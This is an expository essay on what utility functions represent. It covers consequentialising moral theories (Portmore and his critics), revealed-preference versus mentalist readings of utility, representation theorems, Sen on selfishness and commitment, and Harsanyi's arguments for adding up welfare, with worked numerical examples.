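Douglas Portmore hopes to keep utilitarianism's attractive idea, that it can't be wrong to bring about the best outcome, without its unattractive verdicts. By "best" he means the outcome that the agent has most reason to prefer. He argues that people act to make the world go one way rather than another, so it is natural to think that their reasons for acting come from their reasons for preferring some outcomes to others. On this view, a doctor bears a special responsibility for her own promises, so she should prefer the world in which she keeps her promise and two colleagues break theirs to the one in which she breaks hers and they keep theirs, and this explains why she ought to keep it.

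This would be circular if we could decide what she should prefer only by asking what she should do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Portmore's approach avoids this because we have separate intuitions about preferences. If a stranger can rescue only one of two groups from drowning, a mother should hope he rescues the group that includes her child, even if he ought to rescue the other group because it is larger. When our intuitions about preferences and acts conflict, Portmore is willing to revise either, so his theory need not match the original's verdicts exactly.

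Dreier draws the more radical conclusion that a moral theory and its recast version are the same theory in different notation, like a temperature given in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, because he thinks only a theory's verdicts matter. Schroeder notes that Dreier and Portmore can't both be right, because if the two versions are the same theory, neither can be more attractive than the other.

Other philosophers recast theories only because doing so is useful. Seth Lazar, for example, does it to work out what his non-consequentialist theory implies when outcomes are uncertain. This is closest to how decision theorists use a utility function, and it does not imply that consequentialism is true.

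### Same verdicts, different reasons

Schroeder's objection to Dreier is that moral theories explain their verdicts as well as giving them. A utilitarian, a Kantian and someone who bases morality on agreement could all permit the same acts and still disagree about what makes those acts right. We could also use the recipe to turn utilitarianism into a Kantian theory, by claiming that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises happiness, but few people would conclude that utilitarians such as Bentham were Kantians.

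A single ranking can also hide distinctions that matter to the original theory. Schroeder's examples include a doctor who secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. Many people who believe in moral constraints would say that she acts wrongly but brings about a better result than she would have by respecting those wishes. If one ranking has to reflect both the constraint and the results, it must place her act below every permitted alternative. At best, her act ends up next to acts such as giving slightly too little to charity, which seem quite different.

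Schroeder argues, against Portmore, that a recast theory may lose something as attractive as what it gains. For example, to forbid a lie that would prevent many later lies, the theory has to treat the present lie as far worse than the others, which is hard to believe on its own. Someone who thinks the appeal of Portmore's starting point outweighs these drawbacks can reasonably disagree, and Schroeder doubts that argument could settle the matter.

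Muñoz thinks recasting undermines the reason for doing it, which is the idea that it can't be wrong to produce the best outcome. He argues that this idea is compelling only if acting is nothing more than producing outcomes. Someone who recasts a prohibition on killing gives up that view of acting, because she treats killing as worse than letting die even when the effects are the same.

Muñoz imagines a villain who can make people vanish by thought alone, so that two acts can have exactly the same effects. In one case, five people are about to vanish, and the villain saves them by making a sixth vanish. In the other, all six are about to vanish, and the villain saves five. Five people survive in both cases. If the first act is worse, it must be because of how it relates to the situation, since the sixth person was in no danger until the villain acted. But then other facts about the situation,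 such as a right or an earlier promise, could also make an act wrong, and we no longer need a ranking of outcomes to account for them.

Portmore can answer that an act is part of its own outcome, so the outcome of killing includes a killing and the outcome of letting die does not. Muñoz replies that this assumes a difference between the acts and can't explain it. The argument is a problem for someone who recasts a theory in terms of outcomes because only outcomes seem able to matter, but not for a doctor whose U is lower for histories in which she breaks a promise, since her U isn't meant to explain why promises matter.

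Hurley, in *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes*, denies that the verdicts match. Derek Parfit described a vicious gangster who pays for his coffee only because it suits him. A virtuous person also pays, but because she owes the money. Many theories count both payments as right, but Hurley argues that Kant and Aristotle also judged acts by the agent's reasons, and that on their views only the virtuous person acts from duty or acts rightly in the full sense.

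If the recast theory ignores the agent's reasons, it can't reproduce these verdicts. If it includes those reasons, the "best outcome" is just whatever happens when someone acts for the reasons Kant or Aristotle approved of, and the ranking explains nothing. We could write a U to match the verdicts, but, like Shah's U for the twitching robot, it would only restate them. A consequentialist might reply that the gangster did the right thing for a bad reason, and that the bad reason counts against him, not his act. Hurley's argument therefore depends on reading Kant and Aristotle as judging the act itself.

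Philosophers have long disagreed about whether duties explain how outcomes should be ranked or follow from that ranking. W. D. Ross held that if breaking a promise is bad, that is only because it is wrong. Portmore holds that it is wrong because the agent ought to prefer the outcome in which she keeps it. The doctor's U is compatible with either view. It represents only her preference for keeping her promises, which she may have because she already believes she has a duty to Ann.

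## What the utility numbers measure

The doctor's 10 and 8 represent her preferences, so what they measure depends on what a preference is. It could be a pattern in her choices, or a state of mind that causes those choices, such as a desire of a certain strength. Many economists also treat U as a measure of how well the agent's own life goes, which is the only one of these readings that could make a utility maximiser selfish.

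### A summary of choices

Revealed preference theory is the view that preferring x to y just means choosing x over y, or being disposed to. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strict version in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016), Dietrich and List find three claims in it: only choices can test an economic theory, two theories that predict the same choices are equivalent, and a theory should ideally describe choices as maximising some function.

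This reading makes the theory general. People act from habit, impulse, duty and calculation, and psychologists disagree about how these work. If the resulting choices are consistent, a single U can describe them whatever their causes. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, calls this "black-boxing" the causes of choice. Researchers have successfully applied decision theory to rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs from ours.

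Gul and Pesendorfer also use this reading to separate economics from brain science. *A Verdict on Mindless Economics* quotes their example of drug addicts whose purchases fit a utility function. They think refuting an economic theory with evidence about the brain is as absurd as inferring from those purchases that the addicts have no limbic system, a part of the brain involved in emotion. The critic who quotes them finds this more convincing than their dismissal of psychology. If a model assumes that people have certain subjective probabilities, and experiments show that they don't, that assumption is false.

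We also can't infer much from a choice unless we know what the chooser believes. In an example from *Private and Public Preferences*, a man joins a riot against the government. He would rather riot than not, but he may not want a new government. He may just think it is dangerous to stay on the sidelines. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) accepts that economists need to take account of an agent's beliefs when they describe her options. Preference can still consist in what she chooses among the options described that way.

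Another objection is that a preference can't explain a choice if it is nothing more than that choice. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that a theory can explain by unifying, without identifying causes. The doctor's 10, 8 and 0 unify her choices to some extent, because we can use the same three numbers to work out whom she would treat at any success rates the drug might have, though not why she favours Ann.

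### A state of mind

Many philosophers think U describes something in the agent's mind. For example, Spencer (2019) assumes in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism* that U assigns each possible world a number for how desirable the agent finds it, and that this is a real psychological fact about her.

Dietrich and List argue that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, economists could use only choices as evidence and still theorize about the preferences that cause them.

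Dietrich and List's positive argument is that we normally accept the existence of whatever our best scientific theories require, unless we have a reason to doubt those theories. Physicists accept electrons on this basis. The best economic theories of decision-making require something that plays the role of a preference by motivating action, so we should provisionally accept that preferences are real. This is a good argument that preferences are real, but it gives less support to the exact utility numbers. Dietrich and List note that most economists think there is no fact about whether an agent's utility in one situation is twice her utility in another.

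Treating preferences as real also gives economists a reason to look for more evidence. The guest who leaves the last apple might care about being polite or about other people's approval. Her choices at the table could fit either explanation, but we can ask her, or find out what she does when nobody is watching.

Thoma objects that decision theory attributes the wrong mental states to people. We ordinarily explain why someone drinks from a mug by saying that she wants coffee. In decision theory, she prefers a more specific outcome, such as having coffee in the morning when she isn't late and there is enough left for her flatmate. It is implausible that people have a separate attitude to every such outcome, even when they choose for good reasons. Thoma therefore recommends using U to summarise choices, then looking for the simpler desires that explain the pattern. This is a strong objection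 to treating U as a description of ordinary people's minds, but it is weaker for an ideal agent, who has unlimited capacity to compare outcomes in detail.

### A measure of welfare

The case for reading U as welfare is strongest when a well-informed person chooses only for herself. If she picks one of two treatments for her own illness, and nobody else is affected, her choice is good evidence of which treatment is better for her. It may well be better evidence than an official's opinion.

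Gul and Pesendorfer write that in standard economics "welfare is defined to be synonymous with choice behavior". Schipper (2009) quotes them in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?* and imagines a black box that selects x when offered x or y. By their definition, the box has increased its welfare. But if the box turns out to contain a machine, most economists would think it absurd to say that the machine is better off.

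Observing more choices wouldn't settle whether the box contains a person. We could build a machine that makes the same choices as any person from a finite set of options by looking them up in a table. So an economist who attributes welfare to people but not to such machines must be relying on something besides choices.

Schipper also replies to readers who would attribute welfare to any machine with consistent preferences. He proves that no procedure can determine, for every possible machine, whether its choices satisfy a given consistent set of axioms. The proof uses a machine that runs some other program first and makes consistent choices only if that program stops. A procedure that could classify all such machines could also determine whether any given program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. We can still check a machine that has already chosen from every menu in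 a finite set. The black box is the more serious problem, because even perfectly consistent choices don't establish that the chooser has any welfare.

### What a representation theorem leaves open

Meacham and Weisberg (2010), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't settle what U measures. The theorems show that we can represent certain preferences as maximising expected utility. But we can represent a thing as something it isn't, as when we represent a cash machine as a bank teller.

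In one example from the literature, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty. His dispositions to act stay the same, so he still acts to keep Irene Adler safe, even though he now wants her to be in danger. Savage's theorem therefore assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although they no longer describe what he believes and wants.

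To infer what an agent believes and desires from the representation, we need the further premise that if her preferences satisfy the axioms, the probabilities and utilities in the theorem are her actual degrees of belief and strengths of desire. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this premise is either unsupported or uninteresting.

There is no evidence that a utility function describes human psychology, because real people don't satisfy the axioms. Many people would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, though both trips save $10. We could fit a utility function U to these choices by saying that people value bargains for their own sake. But if U includes every bias and impulse in this way, it is just whatever remains of a preference after we account for belief.

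We could make the premise true by defining "utility" as whatever number the theorem assigns. But then telling someone to maximise expected utility would be useless advice, because only people who already do this have utilities in that sense.

A more modest conclusion is that a rational agent acts as if she maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this only restates the starting assumption that a rational agent satisfies the axioms. The conclusion also permits strange behaviour. Suppose drinking a glass of fine whisky has the highest expected utility for Jones, given what he actually believes and wants, but he pours it down the sink. If his behaviour would maximise expected utility for some possible puritan, he has done nothing irrational by this standard.

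These objections matter little for Gul and Pesendorfer, who only want to describe choices. They matter more for anyone who wants to use the theorems to prove that people should act on their beliefs and desires by averaging. Meacham and Weisberg would instead defend that rule the way philosophers defend ethical principles, by weighing its advantages and disadvantages and testing it against particular cases.

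### The same preferences without an average

The doctor's preferences don't even require an average. Let V be 2 raised to the power of U, so that her 10, 8 and 0 become 1,024, 256 and 1. To score a gamble, we raise each outcome's V to the power of its probability and multiply the results:

- Treating Ann scores 1,024^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 32.
- Treating Bob scores 256^0.7 × 1^0.3 ≈ 48.5.

These scores are 2 raised to the expected utilities, 5 and 5.6. Since a higher expected utility always gives a higher score, this method ranks gambles the same way expected utility does. U is unique up to its unit and zero point only if we score gambles by their average utility. So the theorem doesn't show that the doctor calculates an average or wants a high one.

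Probabilities have a similar problem. The philosopher David Christensen proposed that if you are more confident of one event than another, you ought to prefer to stake a prize on the first. This connects belief to preference only through the order of the numbers. Meacham and Weisberg, for example, replace each probability p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2. The doctor's 0.5 for Ann's cure becomes 0, and her 0.7 for Bob's becomes about 1.33. The order is the same, so the new numbers support the same bets, although they break the laws of probability.

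Lyle Zynda replies that only the order of the numbers is real, and that the two sets are like different temperature scales. But then we couldn't say that someone thinks one thing is much more likely than another. Meacham and Weisberg think we need such comparisons to explain, for example, why people hesitate longer when two possibilities seem almost equally likely.

### Easwaran's alternative

*Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran 2014) takes probabilities and utilities as given and works out from them what an agent ought to prefer. One familiar way to do this is to consider many similar choices. If the doctor faced 1,000 independent cases like Ann and Bob's, treating the patient in Bob's position each time would probably yield about 5,600 units of utility, compared with about 5,000 for treating the patient in Ann's. Easwaran rejects this argument because a good series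 of choices can include bad ones, and because no finite series guarantees the better total. The argument is even weaker for a doctor who faces the choice only once.

Easwaran instead starts with dominance, the rule behind Savage's example of the businessman. He then adds rules about when an agent should be indifferent. If she ought to prefer A to B, and ought to be indifferent between B and C, she ought to prefer A to C.

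A coin toss shows how this can extend dominance:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Act A | 10 | 1 |
| Act B | 0 | 9 |
| Act B with its results swapped | 9 | 0 |

Neither A nor B dominates the other. But if swapping the results of two equally likely states doesn't change how good an option is, B is exactly as good as its swapped version. A gives a better result than that version on both heads and tails, so the agent ought to prefer A to B.

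We need a stronger rule to rank acts by their average utility. One such rule is that moving one unit of utility from one state to another equally likely state makes an act no better or worse. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst result would reject this rule, but she could keep the rest of the theory. Easwaran counts this flexibility as an advantage. Rules added later never reverse earlier rankings, and the finished theory yields every preference that expected utility theory does, and some others. It also leaves some pairs of acts unranked.

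This approach explains why an agent should care about expected utility, provided her utilities already have meaningful sizes. It can't derive those sizes from her choices among gambles, because it uses the sizes to determine what she should choose.

### Do equal gaps mean equal strength of preference?

In 1954, Daniel Ellsberg argued that von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers represent a person's choices among gambles, not utility in the older sense of an amount of satisfaction. The person's feelings about the outcomes themselves might not match the numbers. On this view, the four-to-one ratio between the doctor's two steps, from nobody to Bob and from Bob to Ann, doesn't necessarily mean that she cares four times as much about the first.

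Suppose the doctor's desires have strengths of 10 for saving Ann, 6.4 for saving Bob and 0 for saving neither. She dislikes risk, so she ranks gambles by the average of √(10 × strength). This formula turns her strengths into 10, 8 and 0, so she satisfies all four axioms and makes the same choices as before. But the step from saving neither to saving Bob is now 6.4, and the step from saving Bob to saving Ann is 3.6, so she cares less than twice as much about the first step as about the second.

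One reply is that an ideal agent wouldn't have this extra dislike of risk. If she wants one gain twice as much as another, she should be indifferent between a 50% chance of the first and the certainty of the second. U would then measure the strength of her preferences, but this is a further claim about rationality, which the doctor can reject without violating any of the axioms.

Others deny that there is anything more to measure. The Mises Institute's *III. Utility Theory* takes the strictest position, arguing that choices only ever show a ranking because psychological magnitudes have no objective unit. This overlooks gambles, since the doctor's choices among them fix the ratio between the two steps in U. But a supporter of revealed preference can accept the ratio and still say it only describes how the doctor gambles.

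Someone who thinks strength of desire is real can look for evidence of it beyond people's choices. In 1955, John Harsanyi wrote that we learn about other people's utility from their expressions of satisfaction as well as from their choices, as Dietrich and List note. We could ask the doctor which step matters more to her, or observe how long she hesitates. If her answers fitted 6.4 better than 8, we would have some reason to think her U combines desire with an attitude to risk. That would make little difference to a theory of her own choices, but it would matter a great deal to Harsanyi's argument for adding up people's utilities.

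### Is a utility maximiser selfish?

The economist Francis Edgeworth wrote in 1881 that "every agent is actuated only by self interest". According to *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), Sen chose this principle as a clear statement of the view he opposed. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen distinguishes two ways in which concern for others can affect a choice. With sympathy, another person's welfare affects one's own. With commitment, a person chooses an act that she believes will leave her worse off than another act available to her.

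Suppose a doctor gives up a concert to treat a stranger. She could do so for any of these reasons:

| Reason | Is treating the stranger best for her own welfare? | Does it have the highest U? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest: the stranger pays well | Yes | Yes |
| Sympathy: thinking about his pain would ruin the concert | Yes | Yes |
| Commitment: she would enjoy the concert more, but thinks she ought to help | No | Yes |

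In the last column, U summarizes her choices. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, observes that commitment threatens the usual theory more than sympathy does. An economist can accommodate sympathy by letting the doctor's welfare depend on the stranger's, but with commitment the doctor no longer chooses what is best for herself. Peacock also separates sympathy as a feeling from sympathy as a motive, since someone can be upset by another person's pain and do nothing about it.

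We could avoid the problem by saying that whatever she chooses must be in her interest. Sen objects that this makes everyone selfish by definition. A person who gives away all her money and a person who steals money would both be pursuing their own interests, so we would learn nothing about how they behave by calling them selfish.

Sen's "rational fool" is someone with a single ranking that is supposed to represent her interests, her welfare, her view of what she should do and her actual choices. These can all differ. The doctor's U can represent her choice to treat the stranger, but we would need a second ranking to represent the fact that the concert would have been better for her. Sen's argument is compatible with her having a U, as long as we don't expect it to represent all four.

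Economic models often assume self-interest in how they define outcomes. In the simplest model of a consumer, U depends only on the goods she consumes herself, so she has no reason to give anything away. The axioms don't require this restriction, so an agent who cares about other people can also maximise a utility function. Suppose Ann can keep $10 or pass it to Bob, who will then receive $20. If her U is the amount of money she has, she keeps it. If her U also includes 0.6 for each dollar Bob has, passing the money on lowers U by 10 through her loss and raises it by 12 through his gain, so she passes it on.

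Hodgson distinguishes rationality as consistent behaviour from rationality as maximising explicit rewards, which are usually monetary. Hodgson reports that a significant number of economists have abandoned the second idea because so much evidence has accumulated against it. If Ann passes the money to Bob, she is a counterexample to the second idea but not to the first.

Economists can also assume self-interest later, when they use choices to measure welfare. An economist who assumes that the doctor chose whatever was best for herself will count her evening with the stranger as a gain in her welfare, even if she acted out of duty and would much rather have heard the concert.

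## Whether the model leads to adding up people's welfare

An agent who maximises expected utility need not be a utilitarian, even though both add things up. She adds up the utilities of possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, whereas a utilitarian adds up people's welfare. An economist who has measured everyone's welfare still has to decide how to combine the results, and adding them is only one way to do it.

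### Two different sums

When the doctor calculates the expected utility of treating Ann, she adds up the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability because only one of them will happen. She uses a single utility function U, her own, for all of them. A utilitarian instead adds up the welfare of the people in one outcome, and he doesn't weight by probability because they all exist together.

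A utilitarian who is uncertain uses both sums. He gives each outcome o the value

U(o) = w₁(o) + w₂(o) + … + wₙ(o),

where wᵢ(o) is the welfare of person i in that outcome. He then averages U over outcomes, as any expected-utility maximiser does. The axioms require the averaging. They place no condition on how U depends on people's welfare, or on whether it depends on their welfare at all.

In the LessWrong post *Average utilitarianism must be correct?*, Phil Goetz argues that averaging over outcomes commits us to averaging over people. An agent who maximises expected utility doesn't care how evenly utility is spread over her possible futures. If two futures are equally likely, a utility of 10 in one and 0 in the other is as good as 5 in both. An average utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by average welfare, likewise doesn't care how evenly welfare is spread over people. Goetz concludes that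 we must either become average utilitarians or stop defining rationality as maximising expected utility.

Goetz accepts that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem implies nothing about the form of U, so this is an argument by analogy. An early commenter points out that the analogy fails at the independence axiom. Applied to people, the axiom would mean that if outcome A is better than outcome B, A is still better after we add the same extra people to both. Someone who wants a small gap between the best-off and the worst-off has to deny this. She prefers two people at welfare 5 to one at 6 and one at 8, because the gaps are 0 and 2. If we add a third person at 8 to each, the gaps become 3 and 2, and her preference reverses.

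An agent who cares about inequality can still accept independence for lotteries. Only one of a lottery's possible outcomes can occur, which is a reason to think that the value of one doesn't depend on the others. But the people within an outcome all exist together, so a gap in welfare between them can matter.

Even if independence held for people, the theorem would show only that we should rank outcomes by the average of some function of welfare, not necessarily by average welfare itself. That function could be the square root, which gives more weight to gains for people who are badly off.

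Goetz defends the argument with a case about Betty and Veronica, who live in a nursing home and never remember who got the last balloon. You have one balloon to give away each day, and Veronica enjoys balloons slightly more. Goetz thinks that an expected-utility maximiser would have to give Veronica every balloon. A commenter replies that U can apply to the whole series of days. U could be, for example, the square of Veronica's number of balloons multiplied by Betty's number. Over nine days, giving Veronica six and Betty three scores 36 × 3 = 108, while giving Veronica all nine scores 0. An agent with this U shares the balloons and still maximises a utility function. Another commenter objects that this agent isn't adding up the two women's utilities, but that is why it is a counterexample to Goetz's argument.

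### Three parts of utilitarianism

In *Utilitarianism and Welfarism* (1979), Sen divides utilitarianism into three claims. Consequentialism is the claim that we should judge acts by how good their outcomes are. Welfarism is the claim that the goodness of an outcome depends only on people's welfare. Sum-ranking is the claim that we should compare people's welfare in different outcomes by adding it up.

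An agent can have a U that violates welfarism or sum-ranking:

| Outcome | Total welfare | Total welfare, minus 5 for a broken promise | Lowest welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann 40, Bob 40, promise kept | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Ann 40, Bob 40, promise broken | 80 | 75 | 40 |
| Ann 100, Bob 0, promise kept | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Each column gives every outcome a number, so an agent could maximise the expectation of any column. The U that penalises broken promises violates welfarism, because it gives different numbers to two outcomes even though Ann's welfare is the same in both, and so is Bob's. The U that depends only on the lowest welfare satisfies welfarism but violates sum-ranking, because it ranks the outcome with the highest total last.

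A utilitarian therefore needs a separate argument for adding up people's welfare. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves finds almost no such argument in the classical utilitarians. Bentham told his readers to sum up the good and bad tendencies of an act for each person, but didn't explain why summing was the right method. The economist John Harsanyi tried to supply an argument in the 1950s.

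### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's theorem concerns people's preferences and a social preference. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, follow Broome in restating it in terms of what is better for each person and what is better overall. It has these premises:

- The population is finite, and the same people exist in every outcome.
- Everyone's ranking concerns the same prospects, with the same probabilities.
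- For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for her satisfies the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.
- The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall satisfies the same axioms.
- Ex-ante Pareto: if a prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. ("Ex ante" means that we judge prospects before anyone knows the result.)

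We can therefore choose a utility function for each person so that one prospect is better overall than another exactly when it gives a higher sum of everyone's expected utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof for two people also assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur with any outcome for Bob. Harsanyi relied on this assumption from the start but stated it only in 1992. Other proofs avoid it, but the weights may then not be unique.

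Give Ann's worst outcome a utility of 0 and her best a utility of 1, and do the same for Bob. Let V(a, b) be the overall value of an outcome in which Ann's utility is a and Bob's is b, with V(0, 0) = 0 and V(1, 1) = 1.

1. Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads leads to (a, b) and tails to (0, 0). In the other, heads leads to (a, 0) and tails to (0, b). Ann has an even chance of a or 0 in both tosses, and Bob has an even chance of b or 0. By ex-ante Pareto, the tosses are equally good overall.
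2. V satisfies expected utility theory, so ½V(a, b) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b). Since V(0, 0) = 0, V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b).
3. For Ann, a utility of a for certain is as good as a probability a of her best outcome and otherwise her worst. If Bob stays at 0 throughout, ex-ante Pareto makes these prospects equally good overall, so V(a, 0) = a × V(1, 0). In the same way, V(0, b) = b × V(0, 1).
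4. Write p for V(1, 0) and q for V(0, 1). Then V(a, b) = pa + qb.

So overall value is a weighted sum of the two utilities. Ex-ante Pareto also makes both weights positive, because an improvement for Ann alone or Bob alone must count as better.

Someone who values equality will object at the first step. The first coin toss leaves Ann and Bob equally well off however it lands, while the second guarantees that one does well and the other badly. If equal results matter in themselves, the first toss is better, even though both tosses give each person the same chances. Greaves counts this as a principled reason to reject ex-ante Pareto. Diamond's fair coin toss is an objection to a different premise, independence for overall goodness.

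The premise about shared probabilities also matters. Two people may both welcome a bet with each other because each expects to win. Greaves reports Mongin and d'Aspremont's view that we should defer to people about their tastes but not about such factual beliefs.

A small departure from Pareto makes little difference to the result. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, supposes that the overall ranking may favour an option that is no better for anyone, but by at most ε. He proves that overall value then differs from some weighted sum of people's welfare by at most ε/2. If overall value runs from 0 to 100 and ε is 4, the weighted sum is never more than 2 points off. This result doesn't answer someone who thinks equality is very important, because ε would have to be large to allow for their view.

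If we apply the theorem to preferences, as Harsanyi did, we add up everything people care about, including each other. If Ann values each of Bob's dollars at 0.6 of her own and Bob cares only about his own money, adding their utilities counts each of Bob's dollars as 1.6 and each of Ann's as 1. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) develops an alternative that uses geometric means of people's concern for one another. The alternative has to give up the strong Pareto principle, since that principle leads back to adding up people's whole utilities.

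### Weights and comparisons between people

The weights p and q depend on where we set the ends of each person's scale. Suppose Ann's scale runs from a mild headache to perfect health and Bob's runs from death to perfect health. Equal weights would make curing Ann's headache as important as saving Bob's life. We could also multiply Ann's utilities by 10 and divide her weight by 10 without changing the overall ranking. Greaves therefore concludes that the theorem supports at most weighted utilitarianism.

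To get equal weights, we have to be able to say when Ann and Bob are equally well off. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk then add a principle of impartiality: if two outcomes differ only in who has which level of welfare, they are equally good. Take any two levels, x and y. Putting Ann at x and Bob at y must be as good as the reverse, so

U_Ann(x) + U_Bob(y) = U_Ann(y) + U_Bob(x).

Rearranging this shows that U_Bob − U_Ann is the same at x as at y. The two functions therefore differ only by a constant. This constant cancels out when we compare outcomes with the same people, so we can use one function for everyone.

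Philosophers disagree about whether Harsanyi's theorem involves comparisons of welfare between people. Broome has argued that the theorem presupposes them, and Jeffrey has argued that we can derive them from it. Harsanyi thought that anyone who satisfies the premises must act as if she made these comparisons, even if she lacks the facts to make them objectively. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with Harsanyi, because the numbers we add in the proof are amounts of overall value, and the weights connect these amounts to each person's own scale.

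In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) look for a common unit in changes that affect everyone's utility equally. Suppose each person's utility is her amount of one good, such as money, plus some function of her amount of another good. An extra t dollars then adds t to anyone's utility, so a dollar can serve as the unit. Caradonna and Raines extend this idea from real goods to any suitable family of changes in the state of society. They call people's utilities comparable if the change of size t adds t to every person's utility.

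Usually more than one unit is available. For people who satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, Caradonna and Raines show that three familiar rules differ only in the unit. One adds the utilities as they stand, which is Harsanyi's method. Relative utilitarianism first scales each person's utility to run from 0 to 1. Nash welfare multiplies people's gains over a reference outcome, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms. These rules can favour different options. Suppose the worst outcome is 0 for both people, and the best is 10 for Ann and 4 for Bob:

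| Option | Sum | Sum after scaling from 0 to 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann 10, Bob 1 | **11** | 1.25 | 10 |
| Ann 3, Bob 4 | 7 | **1.30** | 12 |
| Ann 6, Bob 2.5 | 8.5 | 1.225 | **15** |

Caradonna and Raines say that we need further economic or ethical reasons to choose the unit. They don't claim that comparable utilities measure how satisfied people feel.

Scaling every U to run from 0 to 1 seems fair because nobody gets extra weight for having large numbers, but it makes the result depend on outcomes that nobody would choose. Suppose we discover another possible outcome, in which Ann stays at 0 and Bob falls to −4. Bob's range doubles from 4 to 8. The first option now scores 1 + 5/8 = 1.625 and the second scores 0.3 + 1 = 1.3, so their order reverses. Bob cares as much as before about the difference between the two options, but that difference is now a smaller part of his range.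 The method also fails for anyone whose U lacks an upper or a lower limit.

### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had published another argument in 1953. It starts from the idea that one prospect is morally better than another if a rational and sympathetic observer with an equal chance of being anyone would prefer it. When the observer imagines being Ann, she takes on Ann's tastes, so her preferences about being Ann match what is better for Ann. If she satisfies the axioms, she ranks outcomes by the average of her utilities for being each person.

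For this observer, each person is a possible outcome of a lottery, so the sum over outcomes is the same as the sum over people. Goetz's argument needs a premise like Harsanyi's to connect the two. Someone can reject that premise and deny that morality depends on what we would choose for ourselves without knowing who we would be, and still satisfy every axiom of expected utility.

John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but concluded instead that we should judge a society by how well off its worst-off members are. He did not allow the people in it to use probabilities. An observer who ranks gambles by average welfare prefers an equal chance of 100 or 0 to a certain 40, while Rawls's rule favours the 40. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) reports that critics have asked how anyone could know that all free and rational people would accept either principle.

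Harsanyi also used a theorem by Marcus Fleming that doesn't involve risk. Its main premise, separability, is that if two outcomes differ only in how they affect two people, everyone else's situation makes no difference to which is better. With at least three people and some technical assumptions, we can take a small gain for Ann as a unit and divide everyone's holdings into gains of equal moral value. One outcome is better than another if it contains more of these units. But the units measure moral value, so we would still have to show that they correspond to equal amounts of welfare.

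### Is the sum a sum of welfare?

Sen raised this question about Harsanyi's other theorems too. They lead to a sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, but a utilitarian wants a sum of welfare. Suppose the square root of a person's welfare gives her utility:

| Outcome | Sum of utilities | Sum of welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Ann 40, Bob 40 | 6.32 + 6.32 ≈ 12.6 | 80 |
| Ann 100, Bob 0 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 100 |

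All of Harsanyi's premises can hold in this case. The equal outcome is then better overall, although it contains less welfare. This is a form of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

The theorem still connects risk and inequality. With square-root utilities, 25 for certain is as good for a person as a coin toss between 100 and 0, since both have an expected utility of 5. For the same reason, two people having 25 each is as good overall as one having 100 and the other 0. If risk were neither good nor bad for people, only the total amount would matter.

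John Weymark pointed out that we can square the expected utility of each of Ann's prospects without changing their order, just as we could score the doctor's gambles by powers of 2. If we use the squares to represent each person's good, overall value is the sum of their square roots rather than the sum of the squares themselves. Weymark concluded that the straight-line relationship depends only on an arbitrary choice of representation.

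Sen questioned whether the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem measure welfare. The answer affects whether the theorem supports utilitarianism or one of its main rivals. Harsanyi did not see the problem. He thought refusing to call the utilities welfare was a "cumbersome camouflage operation", because if Sen accepted the premises, he would still choose policies by maximising a weighted sum of those utilities.

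One way to close the gap is to add Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when its expected welfare is higher. This would make utility a straight-line function of welfare. Broome finds the hypothesis implausible at first sight because it implies that staking your whole welfare on a fair double-or-nothing bet is just as good for you as declining the bet.

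Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest some indirect support for risk neutrality. If impartiality and Harsanyi's premises hold, everyone must have the same utility function of welfare, so the same attitude to risk must be correct for everyone. Neutrality seems a less arbitrary choice for that attitude than any particular degree of caution. This argument is fairly weak, because it seems at least as reasonable to doubt that one attitude to risk is correct for everyone.

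### Broome and Greaves: what an amount of welfare means

Broome's main reply is that we may have no clear idea of amounts of welfare before we bring in decision theory. We can often tell which of two lives is better for someone, but it is much less clear what it means for one life to be twice as good as another, or for two improvements to be the same size. We could then use Bernoulli's hypothesis to define amounts of welfare, so that two improvements are the same size if an even chance of gaining one exactly makes up for an even chance of losing the other.

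Greaves considers the objection a minor dispute about words, and compares "welfare" with "size". Suppose people are moving cubic boxes through doorways of different widths. They can all tell which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, twice the area of a side or twice the volume. If ordinary usage doesn't settle which, we can choose one of these meanings and still be talking about size. Greaves thinks that earlier utilitarians' talk of welfare was probably indeterminate in the same way, and that Harsanyi in effect made it more precise.

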